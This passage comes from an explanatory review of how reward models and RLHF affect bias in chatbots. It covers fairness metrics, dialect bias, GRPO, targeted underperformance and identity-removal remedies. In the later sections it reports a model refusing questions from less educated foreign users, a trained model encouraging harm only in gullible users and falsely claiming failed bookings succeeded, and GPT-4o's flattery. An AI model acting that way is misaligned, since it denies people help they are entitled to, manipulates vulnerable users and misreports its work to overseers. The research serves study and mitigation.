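
$$100\,(1-\text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2n_s}{n_s+n_o}-1\right).$$

If a model answers 100 such questions with 60 "unknowns", 30 stereotyped answers and 10 opposite ones, its score is $100 \times 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 20. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes values near zero as low bias or neutral. A model that guesses at random also scores close to zero, so readers need to know its accuracy to interpret the score.

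Elle had already found large differences between reward models on this benchmark. One model never chose "unknown", while another chose it most of the time. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than about some other groups.

Choi and colleagues trained their reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models. For each question, they chose the answer with the highest reward. The table gives the bias scores for questions that don't contain enough information to answer them.

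| Starting model | Original language model | FARO-dp | FARO-eo (equalized odds) | FARO-cf (counterfactual fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than 2 percentage points. However, the comparison is with the original language model, not with an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data or from choosing answers by reward. A separate test, on predicting employment from American survey data, did include an unconstrained model. In that test, FARO-dp reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

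Equal agreement with different groups of raters also might not reduce stereotypes about the people in BBQ's questions, since raters in every group may hold the same stereotypes.

In another test, the language models wrote ten responses to each prompt about people of various identities, and the FARO reward model picked one. A separate program rated the toxicity of the chosen responses and of responses taken directly from the language models. With FARO choosing, average toxicity fell by 54 to 81 per cent for Gemma, depending on the version of FARO, but by less than 10 per cent for the other two models.

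### From a fair reward to a fair policy

The main theorem of Choi and colleagues is that a policy trained on a FARO reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error, if both start from the same reference model and use the same $\beta$. The experiments don't test this claim because they involve only choosing BBQ answers and picking one of ten responses, neither of which changes the language model.

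The proof assumes that a smaller gap between groups in the reward always leads to a smaller gap in the policy. This assumption can fail when the reference model already treats the groups differently. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, and a policy is fair if it gives both groups the answer their raters chose at the same rate. The reference model gives the chosen answer to group A half the time and to group B a fifth of the time. An ordinary reward model assigns the chosen answers a probability of 60 per cent for group A and 80 per cent for group B, while the fair reward model assigns 80 per cent for both.

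With $\beta=1$, the policy trained on the ordinary reward gives group A the chosen answer 60 per cent of the time and group B 50 per cent. The fair reward raises group A's figure to 80 per cent and leaves group B's at 50, so the gap grows from 10 points to 30. The problem would disappear here if the reference model gave both groups their chosen answer equally often. A developer who wants a fair chatbot therefore has to measure how both the reference model and the reward model treat each group, and then test the trained policy.

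## Whether reinforcement learning reduces or amplifies bias

Three studies of how training on feedback affects a model's bias seem to conflict. Eloundou and colleagues found far fewer gender stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers after reinforcement learning than before. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that human feedback improved what models wrote openly about Black people but not how they judged speakers of African American English. Demir and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model's answers depend more on race and gender.

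### Changing the user's name

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. Eloundou and colleagues had OpenAI's models answer the opening messages of about 1.1 million real English chats as if people with different names had sent them. Some names were typically female or male, and others were typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans.

The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o, to grade pairs of answers to the same message. At first they labeled which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man. GPT-4o rated almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the labels and had it grade whether the pair reflected a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer the stereotype would assign to a woman.

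Answers also differ by chance. When a user asks for "ECE" projects, ChatGPT may suggest projects in early childhood education or in electrical and computer engineering. If it chose each meaning half the time for everybody, a quarter of random pairs would give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter would do the reverse. The researchers subtract one rate from the other:

$$H = P(\text{stereotyped pair}) - P(\text{reversed pair}).$$

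Here $H$ is zero. If women got the education projects 60 per cent of the time and men 40 per cent, the two rates would be 36 and 16 per cent, and $H$ would be 20 per cent.

To check the grader, the researchers had people rate samples of the same pairs. For gender, the grader's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.86. For race, the correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Graders from other companies were mostly no better, although the largest Llama model reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. The results on race are therefore much weaker evidence than those on gender.

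Net gender stereotyping was below 0.1 per cent on a random sample of chats but higher on open-ended tasks. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2 per cent when writing stories, while every other model stayed below 1 per cent on every task.

Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models after OpenAI had trained them on example answers but before reinforcement learning. They used 18 tasks that had shown bias and a random sample of chats. Stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower in the finished models, and a line fitted through all the results showed a drop to about a fifth of the earlier level. The researchers note that OpenAI may have applied other remedies at the same stage as reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole reduction.

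Some of the improvement may also come from better answers in general. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for "Melissa" and with chromosomes in genetic algorithms for "Anthony". The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One pair of responses doesn't prove anything about bias, but a model that reliably gives the right answer has fewer opportunities to treat people differently.

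OpenAI still used the measure in 2026, when its *GPT-5.6 system card* described a test with over 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias on them. The company considers these prompts about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. A reported figure of 1 per cent would therefore mean 10 per cent on the test. The test compares only male and female names, and prompts that exposed an older model's stereotypes may miss new ones. It also compares models with one another, not each model before and after reinforcement learning.

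Names are only one clue to who is asking. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that not all users share their names and that other information probably affects the answers too. Because the method keeps the message the same, it can't detect whether a model responds differently depending on how people write.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues tested exactly that. They adapted the *matched guise* technique, in which linguists play recordings of the same message in two accents or dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. In place of recordings, they used tweets in African American English, 2,019 of them paired with translations into standard American English. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to possible next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".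 For $n$ pairs of tweets, a trait's association with the dialect is

$$q(\text{trait}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(\text{trait} \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in the dialect})}{p(\text{trait} \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in standard English})}.$$

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with speakers of the dialect. If "lazy" were always twice as likely after the dialect version, its score would be about 0.69.

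The prompts never mentioned race, so the researchers called these associations *covert*. For comparison, they measured *overt* associations with prompts that named a racial group. The traits came from a series of studies of American stereotypes that began in 1933, and each had a rating from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

OpenAI trained GPT-3 without human feedback and GPT-3.5 with it, so comparing the two bears on the effect of feedback. When the prompt named Black people, the average rating of the five traits most associated with them rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, and words like "brilliant" and "imaginative" replaced "aggressive" and "lazy". For the five traits most associated with the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

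Such associations can affect decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models tested favoured conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the statement was in the dialect and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to hide their racism. Their evidence also fits a simpler explanation. Raters reject openly racist answers, which changes how a model writes about Black people, but they rarely see anything that reveals what the model associates with a dialect. The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is also imperfect, because the models may differ in more than feedback. It uses only eighteen measurements, too few to rule out a modest change in the covert associations in either direction.

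In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled version by training models themselves and testing them before and after. They used DPO and ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model, to train Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They also used RLOO, which, like GRPO, scores each response against others to the same prompt.

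None of the methods changed the covert pattern much. After DPO, covert scores on paired tweets rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Good and bad traits moved by almost the same amount, so the model's relative judgments barely changed. For overt scores, the standard deviation was 0.232, so some traits moved far more than others, although these scores are noisier because they depend on a few words for each race. DPO changed both kinds of association much less when the researchers first trained the model on example answers.

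Other changes to the training made little difference. The covert pattern persisted when the researchers trained for three times as long, and when they used GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 comparisons into African American English. Mistral began with a different pattern and largely kept it. Llama 3 initially associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with the dialect and neutral ones with standard English, so its starting pattern was not simply hostile.

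Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had much more training, did differ from the original. Its scores depended less on how favourable a trait was, but it associated nearly every trait more with standard English. Heavy training can apparently change covert associations without removing the difference between dialects. Barnhart and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and their data were not designed to correct dialect bias. Their results show that general feedback leaves this bias largely in place, but not whether feedback aimed at it would reduce it.

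*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests that alignment training may suppress the effect of a stated identity while leaving the effect of dialect intact, and reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major training datasets. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweet writers on a scale and showed more dialect bias when they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when they rated each alone. The measured size of a covert bias therefore depends partly on how researchers test for it.

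### Starting from a model with little bias

To isolate what reinforcement learning adds, Demir and colleagues first trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 example prompts that never mentioned people. The resulting model answered different groups in much the same way, but its answers were not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps of GRPO with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, using pairs of prompts that differed only in a stated race or gender that should not have affected the answer.

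The reward on new prompts rose, as intended, but the model became less consistent. Three AI judges scored its answers on whether the advice, the tone and the ability it assumed in the user would stay the same for the other group, and on whether it commented on race or gender without being asked. All four scores fell. In another test, where the model made yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups grew.

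The judges' marks are imperfect evidence. All three judges gave the same mark in 81 per cent of cases, but most marks were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over many answers reduces random error but not any bias they all share. However, the decision test, which did not use the judges, also showed more bias.

However, the model scored better after ordinary GRPO than before it on the race and gender questions that the researchers used from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark. A developer who relied on BBQ alone would have concluded that the training had reduced bias.

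### What GRPO cancels and what it leaves

The researchers traced part of the problem to the reward model. Before training, they had the starting model write 16 answers to each prompt and scored every answer under both versions of the prompt. They kept only answers without words for race or gender that would need changing, so only the prompt differed between the two scores.

The reward model scored answers about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The gap depended on which prompt the answer had been written for. Answers written for the white prompt scored 0.33 points higher under it than under the Black prompt, while answers written for the Black prompt scored only 0.15 points higher under the white prompt. For gender, the gain under the male prompt was 0.38 for answers written for that prompt and 0.09 for answers written for the female prompt.

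These numbers combine two effects. Let $c$ be a constant preference for the white prompt and $b$ a bonus for scoring an answer under the prompt it was written for. An answer to the white prompt gains $c+b$ when scored under the white prompt instead of the Black one, and an answer to the Black prompt gains $c-b$. Therefore

$$c = \frac{0.331+0.153}{2} \approx 0.24, \qquad b = \frac{0.331-0.153}{2} \approx 0.09.$$

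The same calculation for gender gives a constant of about 0.24 and a bonus of about 0.15.

GRPO removes the constant, because it measures each response against the average for the same prompt. Adding 0.24 to every reward raises that average by 0.24 too and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the training scores stay the same. The bonus does not go to every response, however. Suppose two answers are equally good and would each earn a reward of 1 without either effect. With the figures for race, their rewards are:

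| Prompt | Answer written for the white prompt | Answer written for the Black prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a white person | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Mentions a Black person | 1.00 | 1.09 |

GRPO compares answers only within a row. In each row, the answer written for that group scores 0.09 higher, so training makes that answer more likely in its own row and less likely in the other. Removing the large difference between the rows does not prevent this.

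A weak penalty magnifies even a small lead of 0.09, as with the museum answers. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives each group its own answer 52 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$ and 71 per cent with $\beta=0.1$. Demir and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001, which did little to restrain the policy. GRPO can add to the effect because it divides by the standard deviation. If GRPO compared only these two answers, their scores would be 1 and −1, the same as if one had led by 9 points. In practice, other differences in quality would usually dilute the bonus.

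### Comparing both answers under one prompt

A developer might try to fix this by making the average reward equal for the two prompts. But the constant preference of 0.24 would then count as unfair treatment, and training would push answers to the white prompt toward lower scores to offset it. This could make the answers to the two prompts less alike.

*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching*, the most successful of the four remedies in the study, avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, with $y$ and $y'$ as answers to them. A program, written $\tau$, swaps the words for race or gender, so that "she" becomes "he", for example, but "Black Friday" stays as it is. Training then tries to reduce

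$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2+\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2.$$

The first bracket is the average reward under $x$ of answers written for $x$, minus the average reward under $x$ of answers written for $x'$. Any constant that the reward model adds for $x$ appears in both averages and cancels. In the table above, both brackets equal 0.09, which is the tailoring that GRPO misses.

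The method uses this to adjust each answer's ordinary GRPO score. When answers score higher under their own prompt than borrowed answers do, the method reduces the credit an answer gets for scoring well under its own prompt and adds credit if its rewritten version scores well under the other prompt. The size of the adjustment is controlled by $\alpha$, set at 0.1.

The simpler remedies failed. One penalised the model for giving different probabilities to the next word under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests, but its longer answers diverged between the two prompts. When asked about the role of a male change-management executive, the model described strategy and staff resistance, but for a female executive it added a focus on gender inclusion throughout. Another remedy averaged each answer's rewards under both prompts, but an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 would still beat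 one with 5 and 5.

The judges rated Transformed Reward Expectation Matching highest, and its rewards on new prompts stayed close to those of ordinary GRPO. Bias still grew, but more slowly. The formula suggests that this happened because the correction is proportional to the gap in rewards and vanishes when the gap is zero, while the reward model's bonus for tailored answers remains. The two pressures can therefore balance only at a gap above zero. At the end of training, answers still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher under their own group's prompt than rewritten answers from the other group.

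Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions further, but it also lowered the reward and the judges' marks. The method also compares only average rewards, so two groups could receive quite different advice that the reward model scores equally. The swapping program doesn't change names or subtler clues to a person's group.

When the researchers mixed in prompts for which race or gender did matter, the method still improved the judges' marks, but the gap in yes-or-no decisions ended as large as under ordinary GRPO. The model also answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently. The researchers plan to work on a reward model without the bonus, which might be a better long-term solution.

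### How the results fit together

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, including the clue that reveals a person's group.

| Study | Starting point | Clue to the group | Training | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | OpenAI models trained on example answers | User's name | OpenAI's reinforcement learning, perhaps with other remedies | Harmful stereotypes in pairs of answers | 3 to 12 times lower |
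| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3, compared with GPT-3.5 | Stated race, or dialect | OpenAI's human feedback, perhaps with other changes | Traits associated with the group | Overt associations better, covert ones not clearly changed |
| Barnhart and colleagues | Llama 3 and Mistral | Stated race, or dialect | Public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness | Traits associated with the group | Covert pattern hardly changed, overt one changed more |
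| Demir and colleagues | Small model trained on examples without people | Stated race or gender | GRPO with a general reward model | Consistency of answers, and decisions about people | Worse |

The models' starting points explain part of the conflict. A model with almost no bias can hardly improve, whereas OpenAI's models started with stereotypes that training could reduce. The formula for the optimal policy shows how this could happen even if the reward did not depend on gender. Suppose the reference model gives a stereotyped answer to 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, and the reward is 2 points higher for a neutral answer, regardless of who asks. With $\beta=1$, the stereotyped answer falls to 3.3 per cent for women and 1.5 per cent for men. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.8, but the odds of a stereotyped answer remain 2.25 times as high for women as for men.

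Training can therefore make biased answers rare without making the model less sensitive to gender. If the reward also favours different answers for different groups, as Skywork's does, training adds sensitivity. Eloundou and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result, and OpenAI's rewards may also have penalised stereotypes directly.

Dialect bias is different because the training does little to discourage it. A reward for harmless answers can discourage insults about a named group, but it has no direct effect on the traits a model associates with a way of writing unless those associations show up in the answers that the reward model scores.

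The measures also count different things as bias. In an example from Demir and colleagues, a model told a Black user who asked about saving money to look to Black-led banks, nonprofits and churches, but gave a white user general advice. Their judges penalise such a difference because the user did not ask for it. OpenAI's grader would count it only if it classified the difference as a harmful stereotype, and some Black users might welcome the suggestion. The trait scores of Hofmann and colleagues do not measure answers to users, so a chatbot could have strong covert associations and still give speakers of both dialects the same answer.

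Researchers could test these explanations by training two copies of the same model, one on ordinary example answers and one on examples without people, and then running GRPO on both with the same reward model. They would test each copy before and after GRPO with names, stated groups and dialect, using all the measures above. If the starting point is the main cause of the conflict, stereotypes should fall in the first copy and rise in the second.

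## Unequal answers to different users

A chatbot can avoid stereotypes and still serve some users badly, by giving them more wrong answers or refusing to answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested for this by putting a short biography before multiple-choice questions, as if the user had introduced themselves. They compared each model's accuracy on the same questions with and without the biography.

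### What a biography changed

One biography described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another, written in broken English, introduced Alexei, a Russian villager with little schooling who likes fishing and old cars. The questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and the 2024 version of Claude Opus. Newer models have since replaced all three.

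All three models did worse on TruthfulQA when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker. A further experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, for an American and an Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the other two models.

| Biography | Claude, TruthfulQA | Claude, SciQ | Llama 3, TruthfulQA | Llama 3, SciQ |
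|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 88.7 |
| Educated American | 76.5 | 94.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| Educated Iranian | 77.4 | 94.8 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| Less educated American | 74.1 | 91.7 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Less educated Iranian | 66.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 66.0 |

Claude was much less accurate when the user was described as both Iranian and less educated. Llama 3's results are weaker evidence of prejudice. On SciQ, it did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the presence of any biography may have distracted this small model. On TruthfulQA, it gave the less educated Iranian the most accurate answers.

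Refusals explain part of Claude's drop, because the researchers counted a refusal as an incorrect answer. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.6 per cent with no biography. Neither trait alone had this effect. Claude refused 3.0 per cent of questions from less educated Americans and 3.8 per cent from educated foreigners. It would not tell Alexei which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, and offered to chat about fishing instead. Without the biography, it correctly answered that nuclear bombs do.

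The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 per cent of those to less educated users. Some of this may have come from Claude confusing its role with the user's. In one reply, it apparently took the biography as a part to play and wrote in a country dialect about its own scant schooling and skill at repairing cars. The user would still have gone without an answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that language models wrote most of the biographies and that such portraits tend towards caricature, which may have exaggerated the gaps.

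### Newer models

Later studies have found smaller gaps, though none repeats this experiment on the leading models of late 2026. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used plain labels, such as a statement that the user is a senior citizen. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across 18 identities. The labels did not include broken English or mention a village, so the smaller gap may come from the milder test as well as the better model.

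In some uses, social class may affect a model's answers more than race or gender does. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested how four models explained problems to students with different profiles. All four gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families than to those from low-income families, in both Indian and American settings. Caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. Simpler explanations can be better for some students, but family income is a poor way to identify them.

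Users can also get worse answers when the model knows nothing about them except how they write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks and had a model translate them into English at controlled levels of skill. They varied content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling), each on a four-point scale. They then collected answers from 34 open-weight models to 5,000 of these prompts.

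The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they still gave worse answers to less fluent prompts. For four of the five qualities, each extra point for the prompt raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 higher. At 0.14 per point, going from the lowest to the highest level on one quality raises the score by 0.42, about as much as two tenfold increases in model size.

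Part of this effect probably comes from missing information. Prompts with a low content score were meant to be vague and lack detail, but the AI judge could see a full translation of the original request, so a model could lose marks for leaving out something the prompt never mentioned. However, mechanics also had one of the larger effects, and a misspelt request usually contains the same information as a correct one. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55), and the prompts imitate Chinese speakers' English rather than being written by them.

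### Approval from people who cannot check the answer

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have caused some of the gaps they found. Raters who know little about a subject probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. Training on their choices could teach a model to repeat misconceptions to people who seem likely to hold them.

Other research supports the idea that raters reward some answers they should reject. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which RLHF led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. The paper also points out that this does not easily produce different treatment for different people, because a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters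 in general. Flattery learned this way should reach everybody. A model would learn to give worse answers to less educated users in particular only if the raters' approval depended on clues in the prompt about who was asking.

A tendency to agree with users also would not explain why Claude refused Alexei's questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues separately conjecture that training discourages a model from answering people it might misinform. Some refusals fit this conjecture, since Claude wrote that it did not want to mislead a user whose life had not prepared them for technical terms. But the researchers did not vary the feedback or test the models before and after training, so they could not show that feedback caused either problem.

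### Learning who will approve

When users rate answers, the person who writes the prompt $x$ also judges the response $y$, so the prompt contains clues to what that person will like. If 2 users in 100 approve when a chatbot encourages them to take drugs, and the other 98 approve only of sound advice, a chatbot that always gives sound advice gets 98 approvals, while one that uses the clues to encourage only those 2 gets all 100.

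Williams and colleagues showed that training can find this solution. They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it answer simulated users who were tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. Another language model rated the answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, using a method that needs only ratings of single answers rather than comparisons between answers, then collected new conversations and repeated the cycle. Even when only 2 per cent of users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the researchers did not tell it that those users were gullible.

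Standard tests did not detect the change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Adding general safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, but it had an odd side effect in a separate task, where the chatbot's attempts to book a trip always failed. Ordinary training taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

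All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. The experiment therefore shows that feedback can produce targeted harm, but not that it has done so in a commercial chatbot. Susceptibility is not a protected attribute, though a model that uses writing style or life story to identify susceptible users might also treat some social groups worse.

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case with real users. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the flattery, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. OpenAI believes the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much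 on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for flattery, and it relied on the approval of users who had tried the model and seemed to like it. The episode shows that approval can rise while answers get worse, and that a trial judged on average approval can miss the decline. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it remains unclear whether the flattery targeted particular users.

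### How the clue to identity changes the result

People seldom introduce themselves with a biography like Alexei's, but there are other ways to tell a model who is asking. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of clue on 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law. The right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race, and the table shows how often GPT-5.2 identified a user as Black from each clue.

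| Clue | Form it took | GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A note that the user is, for example, a Black man | 99.3% |
| Name | A note with a first name such as Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | The question itself in African American English | 9.7% |
| Conversation history | Earlier chats by Black participants in PRISM or Community Alignment | Under 2% |

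The study covered nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of them, one clue showed a statistically significant advantage for Black users and another showed a statistically significant disadvantage. Clues about gender also conflicted in this way in eight combinations. An audit that used a single clue would have contradicted the majority of clues about 32 per cent of the time for race and 23 per cent for gender. These figures measure disagreement, not error, because the majority may be wrong.

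Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found that the clue to a user's traits also affects whether an audit detects a difference. They tested seven models on 24 combinations of task and trait (age, gender or race). Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations when the user's own message stated the trait, but in one when the only clue was a name in the system's instructions. With real conversation histories, which the researchers consider the most realistic clue, answers differed significantly in nine.

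These results suggest that a name may be one of the weakest clues to a user's identity that a researcher can choose, so the low rates of stereotyping in OpenAI's name-swap study may understate the problem. Tests with explicit labels can overstate how unequally a model treats people who never mention their gender, because the model may take an unprompted "I am a woman" as a request to adapt its answer.

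Models can also respond to a clue without drawing any conclusion about the person. OLMo 2, one of the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) likewise found that the topic of earlier conversation explained most of the differences between users. Someone who had talked about pets, for example, was more likely to get advice to see a doctor. Such differences can still do harm. If one group talks about pets more often, its members will get different medical advice, much as the insurer in a hypothetical example by Kusner and colleagues overcharges a group that happens to prefer red cars.

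An auditor can use several clues to a user's group and report the results for each clue separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. To estimate the effect on real users, the auditor would also need to know how often people in each group write in the dialect, give their names or discuss particular topics.

### How many questions a test needs

Small gaps in accuracy require large tests. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly for one group and 76 per cent for another. An auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap (80 per cent *power*) with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If each group gets different questions, drawn at random, the number needed per group is

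$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.80(1-0.80)+0.76(1-0.76)\big]}{(0.80-0.76)^2} \approx 1{,}700.$$

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the test's power. Detecting a gap of 2 points, half as large, would take roughly four times as many questions.

A paired test asks every question once for each group. Some questions are easy and some are hard no matter who asks, and in an unpaired test this variation can hide the gap. Pairing removes it, because a question that the model gets right for both groups, or wrong for both, does not count towards either. Suppose the model is right only for the first group on 7 per cent of questions and only for the second on 3 per cent. The gap is still 4 points, but the number of questions needed is now

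$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.07+0.03-0.04^2\big]}{0.04^2} \approx 480.$$

The more often the two results agree, the fewer questions the paired test needs. If the model's success for one group were independent of its success for the other, the results would differ on about 34 per cent of questions, and the paired test would need 1,700 questions too.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked the same questions for every biography but used a chi-square test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. With 817 questions, an unpaired test can reliably detect a fall from 80 to 74 per cent, but not a fall from 80 to 76. A paired analysis of the same answers might have detected smaller gaps.

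An auditor needs many biographies, names or conversations for each group, and asking more questions cannot make up for having too few. A thousand questions asked with Alexei's biography measure precisely how a model treats Alexei, but it could treat other Russians with little schooling differently. The auditor should also ask some questions twice without changing anything, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

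### Removing identity before answering

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose removing irrelevant facts about the user from a prompt before the chatbot answers it. In their method, *identity-robust generation*, a program finds phrases that state traits such as age, religion or occupation. A language model then checks whether each phrase affects the information the user needs. If a phrase doesn't, the model deletes it or replaces it with a neutral word such as "individual". An optional last step adapts the style of the chatbot's answer to the user and discards the new version if its meaning has changed.

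The researchers had reason to think this would work without retraining the chatbot. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the internal signals of Llama 3.3. It was right 86 to 87 per cent of the time, whichever identity the prompt mentioned. The model apparently had the same information available for every user but used it unequally.

To measure unequal treatment, they took a model's score $s_i$ for each identity $i$ and computed the average distance from the mean score $\bar s$:

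$$\text{PB} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}|s_i-\bar s|,$$

where $I$ is the set of 18 identities. Over three models and four tests, covering factual accuracy, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and safety, the method reduced this "personalisation bias" by 77 per cent on average. The largest gap, for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on general knowledge, fell from 4.5 points to 0.25. Most of the others had been below 1 point to begin with. Simply telling a model to ignore the user's identity worked less reliably, and on the safety test it made the gaps 32 per cent larger.

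Some of this success follows directly from the design, because removing the irrelevant phrase leaves every user asking the same question. Any remaining gap comes from chance or from phrases that the program handled wrongly. A more informative finding is that the rewriting did little damage. Llama 3.3 scored 80.5 per cent on TruthfulQA with the method and 80.3 per cent on prompts that had never mentioned an identity.

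People who checked 500 rewritten prompts agreed with 98.8 per cent of them. In one of the mistakes, the method deleted the word "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. The same mistake in a medical question could remove a fact needed for the diagnosis, and trivia questions are a weak test of that risk. Users may also mention their circumstances because they want the chatbot to consider them, even where the facts would be the same for anyone. The optional last step can restore a suitable tone, but it cannot add advice that the neutral answer left out.

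The method removes only what users state openly. It would delete a sentence about Alexei's village but leave his broken English, and it does not address the dialects and past conversations that affected answers in the other studies. A developer could have a program rewrite every prompt in standard English, which might help with spelling. But if the prompt is vague, the program has to guess what the user meant, and a wrong guess would be harder to notice than a clumsy sentence. The chatbot could ask the user instead, but this would add a step that fluent writers would seldom have to take.

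## Personalisation and who benefits from it

Removing facts about users makes a chatbot treat them alike, but people who ask the same question often want different answers. Personalisation uses information about each user to adapt the chatbot's answers to them.

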